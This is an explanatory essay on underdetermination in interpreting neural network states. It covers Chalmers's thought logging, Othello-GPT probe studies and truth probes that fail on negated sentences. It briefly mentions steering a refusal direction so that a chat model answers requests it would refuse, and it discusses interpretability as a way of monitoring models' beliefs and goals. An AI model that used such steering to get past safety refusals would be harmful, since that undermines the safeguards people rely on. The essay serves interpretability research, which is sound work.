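# Underdetermination in interpreting neural network states

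## What it means to read a proposition off a network state

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers and turns those lists back into text. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens in between. Some of their explanations are sentences about what the model thinks or wants, such as "the model believes the key is in the chest" or "the model aims to win the game." The same network state, meaning a list of these numbers, usually fits more than one such sentence. A state that fits "the model believes the key is in the chest" may fit "the model is supposing, for the sake of a story, that the key is in the chest" equally well, yet a model that believes this may behave quite differently from one that only supposes it. When the evidence does not single out one answer, philosophers say that it underdetermines the answer.

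Knowing a system's stance towards a sentence matters most when the sentence is about something dangerous. As the philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an AI system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Someone who could read the topic off the network, but not the stance towards it, could not tell which of these systems they were examining.

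### Activations and weights

Take the sentence "The key is in the chest" and feed it to gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose dimensions are public. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; suppose that each of the six words makes one token. It gives each token a list of 2,880 numbers and passes the lists through 36 layers, one after another. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result to them. In doing so it can draw on the lists of earlier tokens, which is how the list at "chest" can come to carry information about the key. After the last layer the model turns the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary of 201,088, and the scores settle how likely each token is to come next. (The figures come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).)

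An activation, or network state, is the list of numbers that one layer holds at one moment of this process. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which presents a tool for putting activations into words, describes them as the numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out. For the six-word sentence there are 6 × 36 = 216 such lists, or about 622,000 unlabeled numbers.

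The weights are the numbers that the model uses to compute each layer's list of activations from the previous layer's, and gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion of them. Training sets the weights and they stay fixed afterwards, so a new sentence changes only the activations.

Chalmers ties this to an older distinction between dispositional and occurrent attitudes in people. Someone who is fast asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. This belief is dispositional, meaning the person holds it even when not thinking about it. Judging right now that France has won more medals than Australia is occurrent, meaning it happens at a particular time. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode the dispositional attitudes and the activations the occurrent ones. So a claim about one activation is a claim about the model's occurrent attitude at that token, and it may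 be true even if the model has no matching dispositional one.

### Propositions and attitudes

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses. "The key is in the chest" and "The chest has the key in it" express the same proposition, which is either true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines propositions as the primary bearers of truth and falsity and the shareable objects of attitudes such as belief.

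On one view, a proposition is a structure made of concepts, much as a sentence is made of words. On a coarser view, it is just the set of possible situations in which it is true. The coarser view implies, oddly, that "2 + 2 = 4" and "3 + 3 = 6" express the same proposition, since both are true in every situation. But it is useful for studying networks because it applies even to states that are nothing like sentences. A mouse's internal map of a maze, for example, is consistent with some layouts and not others, so it has this kind of content even though no sentence spells it out.

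A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy splits a report of such an attitude into three parts: Ahmed (the subject) hopes (the attitude) that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life (the proposition). Someone else may doubt or fear the same proposition. Belief and desire are the standard examples of attitudes. Credence is degree of belief. A person with a credence of 0.25 that it will rain today thinks the chance is one in four. Supposition is taking something as given to see what follows. For example, someone might suppose that it is raining and conclude that, if so, there will be no match.

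The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that philosophers often distinguish belief-like attitudes from desire-like ones by their direction of fit. A belief that does not match the world is mistaken and should be changed, while a desire that does not match is only unsatisfied, and the remedy, if there is one, is to change the world. This will matter for the choice of method, because a desire can be strong and steady even when its object is absent.

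Much work on networks identifies only concepts. Researchers find a pattern that occurs with cats, or with the Golden Gate Bridge, and label it accordingly. Chalmers argues that this is not enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, the content could be "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and a list of active concepts would be the same in both cases. Knowing the proposition would not be enough either. If a state represents that the members of some group are unsuccessful, the system might believe this, aim to bring it about, or merely suppose it to work out what would follow, and it would behave differently in each case.

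### What goes into a reading

A reading is a claim that a given network state carries a given attitude to a given proposition. Anyone who proposes a reading has to choose the state, the attitude and the proposition, and could be wrong about any of them.

Researchers who read a proposition off a network state have picked out a part of that state. The part might be a single number, or a direction, which is a weighted combination of many numbers. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call this part the vehicle, to distinguish it from the content it carries, and complain that researchers use "feature" for both. They also doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. Some popular methods divide it into more or fewer pieces depending on the experimenter's settings, with no principled basis for preferring one division to another.

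Researchers who say that a network believes a proposition have also chosen belief over other attitudes it might have. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) point to acceptance as an easily overlooked alternative. To accept a proposition, in the sense they borrow from the philosopher Michael Bratman, is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer might accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial. Like belief, acceptance guides action and has to be more or less consistent, but it changes with the practical stakes, while belief depends on evidence and stays stable across contexts. Researchers can't detect that difference from a single state in a single context, so Friedman and Duede want them to observe the system's behaviour in many settings.

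Investigators also choose which proposition to look for. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on Othello moves and looked inside it for the state of the board. One can describe a tile as black or white, or as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. "Black" and "mine" pick out the same tiles on black's turn and opposite tiles on white's. Friedman and Duede note that searching the network's states for these two descriptions gives very different results. An investigator who had thought of only one could have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the network represents, or about whether it represents the board at all.

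### Chalmers's programme

Chalmers's name for the search for readings is propositional interpretability: explaining what an AI system does in terms of its attitudes to propositions. The long-term aim is what he calls thought logging. A thought logger would take in the facts about a system's computations (and, where they matter, facts about its surroundings) and put out a running list of the system's attitudes. His sample log comes from a system playing chess. Slightly reworded, it has these entries:

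| Type of entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | The system wins this game |
| Judgement, credence 0.8 | Moving the queen to f8 leads to a win |
| Goal | The system moves its queen to f8 |
| Action | Queen to f8 |

The log contains an explanation of the move as well as a record of it. The judgement connects the larger goal to the smaller one, and the smaller goal leads to the move. If the log listed only the contents of these attitudes, without marking which are goals and which is a judgement, it would no longer contain that explanation.

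A complete log is probably impossible. A system that believes *p* arguably also has a dispositional belief in "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so the list would never end. Chalmers proposes logging only the occurrent attitudes, or only the most important ones. He also describes reason logging, which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it, and mechanism logging, which would record the internal process responsible for each attitude. A log entry that includes the mechanism is a full reading, because it identifies the attitude, the proposition and the relevant part of the state.

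Nobody has built such a logger. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder at least has output of the right form, since it turns an activation into ordinary sentences without needing a predefined list of candidate propositions. But Anthropic warns that the sentences can be wrong. In one case, the output attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. An error about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch because, unlike this one, it can't be checked against the text.

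One objection to the programme is that language models have no minds and therefore no beliefs to log. Chalmers responds with a looser notion, generalized propositional attitudes, which does not require a mind. For example, a thermostat plausibly represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal that it be at 70. In a later talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he speaks similarly of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. This seems a reasonable way to set aside the question of minds, but it does not make it easier to choose among readings, such as whether a system quasi-believes something or quasi-supposes it.

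### Information and use

Philosophers have many theories of what gives a mental state its content, which could help explain what would make one reading of a network state right. Chalmers finds two kinds of principle in most of these theories.

Under information principles, a state's content depends on what causes it. A state represents X if it occurs when X is present under the relevant conditions, which are often those in which the system evolved or learned. On this account, neurons that fire at edges of a certain slant represent such edges because the firing correlates with them and did so in the animal's evolutionary past.

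According to use principles, what a state represents depends on its effects. A state represents X if it drives further processing, and ultimately behaviour, related to X. The best-known use principle is about desire. Roughly, a system desires *p* when it acts in ways that would bring about *p* if its beliefs were true.

A thermostat shows why one might want both information and use principles. Its sensor reading varies with the room's temperature, so an information principle handles "the room is at 60 degrees" well. The setting of 70 does not vary with the room's temperature, and on a cold morning it stays at 70 while the room is colder. The setting can be identified as a goal only by its effect, which is to keep the heating on until the room warms up. Chalmers reports that many people believe neither kind of principle is sufficient alone. Information principles work well for perception but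 badly for abstract matters such as addition or democracy. Use principles handle abstract matters better, but often leave more than one content possible.

Each kind of principle has its counterpart in the laboratory.

Researchers apply the information principle by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from activations alone. Friedman and Duede describe the usual procedure for truth. The researcher feeds a model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe on those activations with the labels "true" and "false". If the probe then labels sentences well, the researcher infers that the layer represents truth. The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each number in the activation by a coefficient, add up the products and a constant, and label the sentence "true" if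 the total is above zero. For example, if a layer held just three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the trained probe had the coefficients (1, 0, 2) and the constant −1, the total would be 2 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the label would be "true".

Correlations like this are easy to find, and a layer can carry information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Training a probe also requires correct labels, which are easy to get for a board game but hard to get for most of what people ask language models about. It is not obvious how to train a probe for goals at all, because a network can have a goal that isn't fulfilled.

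An intervention applies the use principle by deliberately changing an activation to see what changes downstream. Researchers may delete part of an activation (ablation), copy in the corresponding part from a run on different text (patching), or push the activation along a chosen direction (steering). In the three-number example, subtracting (0.8, 0, 1.6) gives (1.2, −1, −1.1), and the probe's total falls from 2 to −2. The researcher wants to know whether the model now goes on as if the sentence were false, since the change in the probe's answer follows from arithmetic alone. In the Othello network, the experimenters changed a state that their probe classed as "black tile on e4" into one that it classed as "white tile on e4", and the network then made moves that better suited a white tile. Chalmers reasonably takes this as stronger evidence for a content about the board than the probe alone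 could provide. It is weaker evidence about the attitude, since a network that was only supposing a white tile on e4 might pick the same moves.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The shopper cannot have bought six oranges, which would cost $12, but could have bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, or three oranges and four apples. The total price therefore underdetermines the purchase. The shopper still bought one particular combination of fruit, and anyone who looked in the bag would know which. If the shopper had eaten the fruit and lost the receipt, the question might never be settled, but it would still have a right answer.

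A question is indeterminate when no fact, known or unknown, makes one answer right and its rivals wrong. One example is the maximum height of a short man, which no measurement can settle because the word "short" has no exact limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts such questions with borderline cases that only look hopeless. For example, people may be unable to tell by looking at a boy whether he is obese, but his mother can try to settle it with a calculation.

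Indeterminacy is easily confused with underdetermination. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine held that no fact determines which of several rival translations of a foreign language is correct. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that this was only the ordinary underdetermination found in every science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the distinction rather than dismissed it. The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) applies Quine's worry to thought logging, where it would mean that there may be no unique sequence of attitudes for a log to record.

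Whether a state's meaning is underdetermined or indeterminate affects what a researcher should do next. Suppose that the state at "chest" fits both the belief that the key is in the chest and the mere supposition that it is. If this is underdetermination, the researcher needs more evidence, and can get it by asking the model where the key really is, or by changing the state and seeing which later answers change too. If it is indeterminacy, no experiment will help, and naming one attitude in a report would overstate what there is to know. A researcher stuck between two readings can't tell from that alone which case applies, so it makes sense to look for better evidence before concluding that there is nothing to find. The practical problem is to decide which of the readings that fit a state, if any, one may assert.

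## Listing the rival readings of one state

A researcher needs to list the possible readings of a state before choosing among them. The full list is usually far longer than people expect, and a very small example shows why.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose a network reads short stories about a room, and the stories differ in three facts: whether the key is in the chest, whether the door is locked and whether the lamp is lit. These yes/no facts allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. On the coarse view, a proposition is the set of situations in which it is true. Each situation is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2^8 = 256 propositions about the room. One of them, "The key is in the chest", is true in four situations.

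Now suppose that one number in the network's state is always either high ("on") or low ("off"), and that a researcher has recorded it in five of the eight situations:

| Key in chest | Door locked | Lamp lit | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes | on |
| yes | yes | no | on |
| yes | no | yes | on |
| no | yes | yes | off |
| no | no | no | off |
| yes | no | no | not observed |
| no | yes | no | not observed |
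| no | no | yes | not observed |

A proposition fits this record if it is true in the three "on" rows and false in the two "off" rows. It can be true or false in each of the three unobserved rows, so 2^3 = 8 propositions fit. One is "the key is in the chest". Another is "the key is in the chest, and the door is locked or the lamp is lit". These two differ only when the key is in the chest, the door is unlocked and the lamp is out. If the network might believe, suppose, want or fear each of the eight, there are 8 × 4 = 32 readings.

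In general, n facts give 2^n situations and 2^(2^n) propositions, and observing m different situations leaves 2^(2^n − m) of those propositions. Observing another situation halves the number of propositions that still fit, while adding another fact squares the total number of propositions. Twenty facts give 1,048,576 situations. After observing 10,000 of them, we still have 2^1,038,576 propositions that fit, a number with more than 312,000 digits.

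These figures assume that every combination of the facts is possible and that the state is on exactly when the proposition is true. More propositions fit if the researcher allows for occasional errors, or takes the finer view of propositions, on which two sentences can be true in all the same situations and still express different things. The factor of four also assumes that the observations narrow down each attitude equally, which they probably don't, since a record of where the key was is weak evidence about the network's desires.

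The most important assumption is that every set of situations counts as a possible reading. Most of the 2^1,038,576 sets have no short description, and nobody would propose them as the meaning of a state. A preference for simple readings would exclude nearly all of them, but that preference needs its own justification. Without that preference, observation can't narrow the list to one proposition until it has covered every situation.

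### Overlapping directions

The count treats a state as a single switch, but in a real network, interpreters must first work out which part of the activation carries what. Tsvetkov's draft paper, *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, attributes this difficulty to superposition. Networks encode more features than they have neurons, so the directions for different features overlap, and one activation lies partly along many of them. In Tsvetkov's toy example, a single activation lines up to varying degrees with directions for believing that Alice admires Bob, for believing that Carol trusts Dan and for wanting to visit Peru. The possible interpretations multiply because it is unclear which concepts the activation encodes, which proposition they make up and which attitude the network takes to it. Researchers who only label concepts don't have to settle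 the proposition or the attitude, so Tsvetkov thinks the problem is worse for Chalmers's programme than for its competitors.

Two readings of the same activation can both be correct, because an activation is a list of thousands of numbers and can carry information about Alice and about Peru at the same time. They are rivals only where the same part of the activation would have to count as evidence for both.

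A sparse autoencoder may help with the overlap. This second network learns a long dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries, each ideally standing for one concept. Tsvetkov accepts that this reduces ambiguity about concepts but doubts that it will do the same for attitudes to whole propositions. Some concepts appear only once in a billion tokens of training text, and capturing even one of them may take a dictionary of about a billion entries. A list of active entries also leaves out how the concepts combine, as with "kill" and "humans".

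Feng and colleagues found that when a text states that Bob lives in Peru and Alice lives in Laos, a language model's activations for "Bob" and "Peru" share a component that works like a tag. These tags might fill this gap, and a probe can use them to recover who lives where. Tsvetkov replies that two concepts with the same tag are still two separate concepts. On this view, the probe puts the proposition together, and the network itself may hold only tagged concepts. The objection is strong if a proposition is a structure built out of concepts, but much weaker on the coarse view, because the tags already make the network's state differ between situations in which Bob lives in Peru and those in which Alice does.

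### Contents that are easy to confuse

Because 2^1,038,576 candidates are too many to write out, a researcher can go through the kinds of rival that are likely to matter and look for an example of each.

Some properties coincide in the data. An earlier study had reported that the language model Llama-2 represents where named places are. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how well fragments of two to four characters from the names could predict the locations. For places in New York City, the fragments accounted for about 33% of the variation in location, because many of the names contain a borough or a number. Probes on Llama-2's activations had accounted for 22% in a smaller version of the model and 36% in a larger one. So for New York, "this place is in the north of the city" and "this name contains 'Bronx'" both remain possible readings. For places across the world, the probes did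 clearly better than the fragments, so the location reading is much safer there.

Garg found the same difficulty with probes that read a user's age, gender, education or economic status from a chatbot's activations. The probes were 94–98% accurate, but a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation reached 92–98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so it is hard to tell whether the activations encode "the user is elderly" or just "the user has mentioned grandchildren".

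The logical consequences of a candidate reading are also candidates. Anyone who believes that the key is in the chest will presumably agree that the key is in the chest or the moon is made of cheese. "*p*" and "*p* or *q*" differ in truth value only when *p* is false and *q* is true, which never happens if *q* is absurd enough. The two readings need not compete, since both might correctly describe the network's state, but a thought log could never hold every such consequence, so the problem is choosing which to include.

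Chalmers suggests logging only occurrent or important attitudes. Tsvetkov objects that a log of occurrent attitudes would miss, for example, a stereotype in the weights that skews a model's answers without ever becoming an active thought. Importance is hard to define, and if it means having a measurable effect on behaviour, the log will omit attitudes whose effects are indirect or only add up over time. Another option is to compress the logical consequences into a single entry, "every proposition of the form *p* or *q*", but that entry would not help explain why a chess system moved its queen to f8.

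Tsvetkov thinks the most promising reply is that networks take shortcuts and never encode most of the consequences of what they believe. For instance, a network trained on routes through Manhattan gave correct directions, but the street map that researchers reconstructed from its output contained impossible streets. The network had apparently not encoded what its directions implied about the city. But nobody knows how many consequences such shortcuts leave out.

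A more basic objection is that an entry for "*p* or *q*" doesn't show whether the network has stored it or works it out. One network might store *p* and, when asked about "*p* or *q*", look up *p* and apply a general routine for "or". Another might have stored "*p* or *q*" separately. A log of dispositional beliefs would give both networks the same entry. Yet if an engineer deleted *p* from both, the first would lose its grounds for "*p* or *q*", while the second would still affirm it. Anyone who wants to predict what a correction will do needs to know which kind of network they have.

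Rival readings also arise because a state has both near and far causes. A state that is active whenever a text describes rain may represent rain, or the word "rain" and words that often appear with it, such as "umbrella". Landau and Keren (2026) describe the same problem for sight in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. A dog causes a brain state through a pattern of reflected light and an image on the retina, and the chain of causes alone gives no reason to pick the dog, rather than the light or the image, as what the brain state is about.

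For a network that has only received text, a serious candidate for what a state represents is its near cause, the text. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses an experiment by Abdou and colleagues, who found that language models' activations for colour words are arranged a little like the colours themselves. Words for similar colours produce similar activations. But people also use words for similar colours in similar sentences, so the activations might reflect word use rather than the colours.

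### Fodor's disjunction problem and the frog

A state might become active when a cat walks past, and also when a cat-like dog walks past at night. One reading is that the state means "cat" and misrepresents the dog. Another is that it means "cat, or cat-like dog at night", in which case it has never been wrong. If the only test is how well the content matches the occasions on which the state occurs, a disjunctive reading like the second will always fit best, because we can add every apparent error to the content as another "or". But a state that can't be wrong doesn't seem to represent anything, so matching occasions can't be the only test.

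The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. In Landau and Keren's version, a horse in poor light triggers the state that normally goes with dogs. The problem is also practical, because a researcher who reports that a model has a false belief has already rejected the reading on which the belief is true but has a broader content, such as "dog or horse in poor light".

Frogs raise a similar puzzle. A frog snaps its tongue at small dark things that fly past. In its surroundings these are nearly always flies, but it will snap at one that isn't. The state that triggers the snap could therefore mean "fly" or "small dark thing". Teleosemantics, a family of theories, interprets a state by what it is for. Williams reports a version by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which frogs kept the habit of snapping at small dark things because those things tended to be flies, or at least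 nutritious. Being small and dark didn't help feed the frogs. The frog's task is therefore to catch flies, and it fails when it catches something else. This rules out "small dark thing", though "fly" and "food" both seem to remain possible.

The counterpart for a language model is its training. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard the news and nobody has retrained the model. When asked for the capital, the model answers "Warsaw", which is a failure if its task is to name the capital but a success if its task is to produce the most likely next word. In the first stage of training, the weights change only according to how well the model predicts the next token, which favours reading its states as being about words. Later training often rewards answers that human raters approve of, and insofar as raters judge answers by the facts,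 it becomes more plausible that the states are about the world.

I think this usefully narrows the field, but the evidence for it is not in the activation. Someone who has only the weights can't look up what kept a given habit in place. In a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a person. According to classical teleosemantics, the copy's brain states mean nothing because they have no history, although they work exactly as the original's do. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea's view is that the copy would start to acquire contents once it began to learn from its surroundings.

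### Attitudes and owners

Even when the proposition is settled, the attitude may not be. Researchers have found a direction in the activations of chat models that controls refusal: changing it makes a model refuse requests that it would have answered, or answer ones that it would have refused. Tsvetkov notes that one could read this as a desire not to answer. It could also be a belief that the request is harmful, since a model with that belief would presumably refuse too. Later studies found many directions that produce refusals, and some of these seem to differ in content, with one resembling a desire to keep to a policy and another a desire to be a responsible assistant. An intervention that reliably changes what a model does can therefore leave open both what the model wants and whether wanting is the right attitude at all. (Belief and acceptance are even harder to separate.)

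The attitude may also belong to someone else. Suppose a language model is continuing a detective novel whose narrator is convinced that the butler is innocent, though the author has planned from the start that the butler did it. A state that carries "the butler is innocent" might be the model's own belief, but it is more likely part of the model's picture of the narrator. If so, the model represents the narrator as believing the butler is innocent, and it can still represent the butler as guilty. The same applies when a chatbot plays a character. A researcher who finds "I want to escape" in its activations needs to ask whether "I" refers to the model, the character, or the person whose story the model is imitating.

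### The Othello network

Researchers have studied a case of rival readings in unusual detail using the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The player who placed a disc on a square may therefore no longer hold it.

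In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, with 512 numbers in each state, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network learned to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, such as "F4", without the rules or any hint of a board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the team removed one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of all possible games, from the training data.

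The team then trained probes to label every square black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network, reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Next they altered the network's state until the nonlinear probe's output showed a different colour on one square, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. If nine moves were legal, for example, they took the network's top nine predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The unaltered network averaged 2.68 errors, and the altered one 0.12. On boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The reading "there is a black disc on e4"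 had therefore passed demanding tests of both prediction and intervention.

It had a rival, however. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes noticing neurons that switched on every other move. One seemed to respond to white on d1 together with black on e2 at odd moves, and to the reverse at even moves. That would make sense if the network kept track of which discs belong to the player about to move. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and compared the probes at their best layers:

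| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Their interventions were simpler too. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", they added the probe's direction for "mine" to the state at each layer. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

The two descriptions are closely related. For the central square e4, which is never empty, let *c* be 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent.

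| Player to move (*t*) | Disc on e4 (*c*) | Owner (*m*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| black (1) | black (1) | mine (1) |
| black (1) | white (−1) | yours (−1) |
| white (−1) | black (1) | yours (−1) |
| white (−1) | white (−1) | mine (1) |

In every row, *m* = *c* × *t* and *c* = *m* × *t*, so anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out either description from the other.

This also explains why the linear probes for black and white failed. Suppose the state carries *m* and *t* along separate directions. A linear probe then needs weights that make *am* + *bt* + *k* positive for black discs and negative for white ones. For black discs, *m* = *t* = 1 or *m* = *t* = −1, so *a* + *b* + *k* and −*a* − *b* + *k* must both be positive. Adding them gives 2*k* > 0. For white discs, *m* and *t* have opposite signs, so *a* − *b* + *k* and −*a* + *b* + *k* must both be negative, which gives 2*k* < 0. No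 weights satisfy both conditions, but a nonlinear probe can combine *m* and *t* to separate the colors, and Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probe learned to do so.

Positions from one player's turns can't distinguish the two readings. Nanda found that a linear probe trained only on those positions was almost perfect on them, and that it worked fairly well on the other player's turns once its output was reversed. The interventions can't distinguish the readings either. When the turn is held fixed, changing e4 from black to white is the same as changing its owner, which is why both teams could succeed.

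The right reading of the direction that the linear probe found is "mine", because the value for a black disc reverses from one turn to the next. The right reading of the activation as a whole is less clear, because a nonlinear probe can recover the colours from it with 98.7% accuracy. The argument for "mine" therefore depends partly on a preference for linear maps. But Nanda and colleagues also found support for it in attention heads, the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier moves. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. They present the episode as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white had seemed the obvious labels to a human observer.

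Later work has mostly strengthened the case for "mine". Garg built a baseline that records which player placed each disc but ignores all flips. It labels squares black, white or empty with 80% accuracy. A linear probe on the network gets only 74%, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks flips. With the labels "mine" and "theirs", the baseline gets 81% and the linear probe 99%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu also found linear representations of the board in smaller Othello networks, including ones with a single layer (*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, 2023).

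The network also seems to have only one linear representation of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) deleted the directions used by a probe with 99.4% accuracy and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, no better than guessing among three labels. It should have found a second linear representation if there were one.

Some rival readings remain. The network may represent a large collection of rules about moves rather than a board. Tsvetkov cites work that found many such rules in the network, for example one that relabels b4, c4 and d4 as "theirs" when someone has just played a4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Vafa and colleagues found a related problem in a version of the network trained on championship games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that two openings can lead to the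 same board, but that version predicts a move after one of them and rejects it after the other. Its states seem to depend on how the position was reached as well as on the position itself. The version trained on random games does not have this problem.

"Mine" is also a misleading word, because the network predicts both players' moves and was not trained to win. "Belongs to the player about to move" has the same content without suggesting that the network is one of the players.

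Even that reading may not be exactly right. Nanda and colleagues counted black discs as "mine" at odd steps and white discs as "mine" at even steps. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) uses the same rule. The rule usually matches whose turn it is, but Cao and colleagues point out that an Othello player with no legal move misses a turn. If white misses one, black moves at an even step, and the rule labels black's own discs as the opponent's. "Belongs to the player about to move" and "is black at an odd step or white at an even one" are therefore different readings, which can be tested against each other on positions after a missed turn.

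## Testing readings by what they predict

Once researchers have listed the rival readings of a state, they can test them on new inputs. Each reading predicts when the state will occur, and a correct prediction supports a reading only where its rivals predicted something else.

In the room with the key, "the key is in the chest" and "the key is in the chest, and the door is locked or the lamp is lit" agree in seven of the eight situations. Suppose the two readings start out equally likely, and the right one predicts the state correctly 90% of the time. A hundred observations from those seven situations leave the odds at 1:1, because both readings give every observation the same probability. Those observations may still rule out other readings, such as "the door is locked". If the researcher finds the state on when the key is in the chest, the door is unlocked and the lamp is out, that one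 observation moves the odds to 9:1 in favour of the simpler reading. A second independent observation like it moves them to 81:1.

### What the label "true" coincides with

Most tests of this kind on language models use truth probes, which are classifiers that label sentences "true" or "false". A probe only learns to predict labels, and in an ordinary dataset, labeling the sentences by many other properties would give nearly the same labels. So a probe's success on new sentences doesn't by itself show that the model believes the sentences the probe marks as true.

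*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) lists some properties that correlate with truth in labelled datasets. Sentences labelled "true" also tend to be widely believed, found in textbooks, easy to verify online and free of the word "not". A probe that tracked one of these properties would do well. It might even do better than a probe for truth, because the people who write the labels make mistakes. One popular dataset includes the claim that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true, but a probe for "commonly believed" would match its label.

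True sentences are often more likely to be written than false ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the truth of simple sentences with the log probability that the language model LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them. The correlation was 0.85 for sentences such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" and 0.95 for sentences about the meanings of Spanish words.

If a chatbot usually answers truthfully, then what is true in a conversation usually matches what the chatbot would say. A state that helps produce the next answer would then look like a state that represents the facts.

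### The first classifier and the word "not"

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives a good reason to expect that models represent truth. A text stating that the sun orbits the Earth is more likely than a correct one to go on to mention an old misconception, so a model that detects the error can better predict the next words.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They generated most of the sentences from tables. For example, they paired the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" with a false version that used 34, a number from another row. They then trained a small neural network on a language model's activations to classify sentences from five of the topics as true or false, and tested it on the sixth. Its average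 accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model. When one of the models was shown a few labelled examples and asked directly, its accuracy was only about 54%.

Testing the probe on a new topic was sensible, because a probe that had only learned which companies go with which countries should fail on sentences about animals. But nearly all the sentences were affirmative, so the readings "true" and "true and without a 'not'" led to the same predictions on every topic.

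Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for another model, LLaMA 30b, and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would give 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann report these accuracies for three of the model's layers:

| Sentences in the test | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
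| Negated facts, with no negations in training | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, with negated company sentences in training | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Negated company sentences, with no negations in training | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Negated company sentences, with negated facts in training | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

If a probe classified 82.6% of the facts correctly and its output didn't change when "not" was added, it would classify 17.4% of the negated facts correctly. The probes actually classified 40.8% correctly, so "not" had some effect on their output, but they weren't tracking truth either. Adding negated sentences on another topic to the training data improved accuracy only a little, even though the training data now also contained the original version of every negated sentence in the test.

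### Two directions

Marks and Tegmark replied with simpler sentences and larger models. They plotted LLaMA-2-13B's activations for true and false sentences about cities and for the negated versions of those sentences. In each set, the true sentences separated from the false ones, but along different directions. The two directions were opposite in early layers, roughly at right angles further on, and aligned in later layers. The directions separating true from false "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences were also opposite in the 13B model, but the same in the 70B model.

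Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model might represent a second property, such as "close association", alongside truth. Paris and France are closely associated, whether or not the sentence denies that one is in the other. Let *T* be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let *N* be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Association is then *A* = *T* × *N*:

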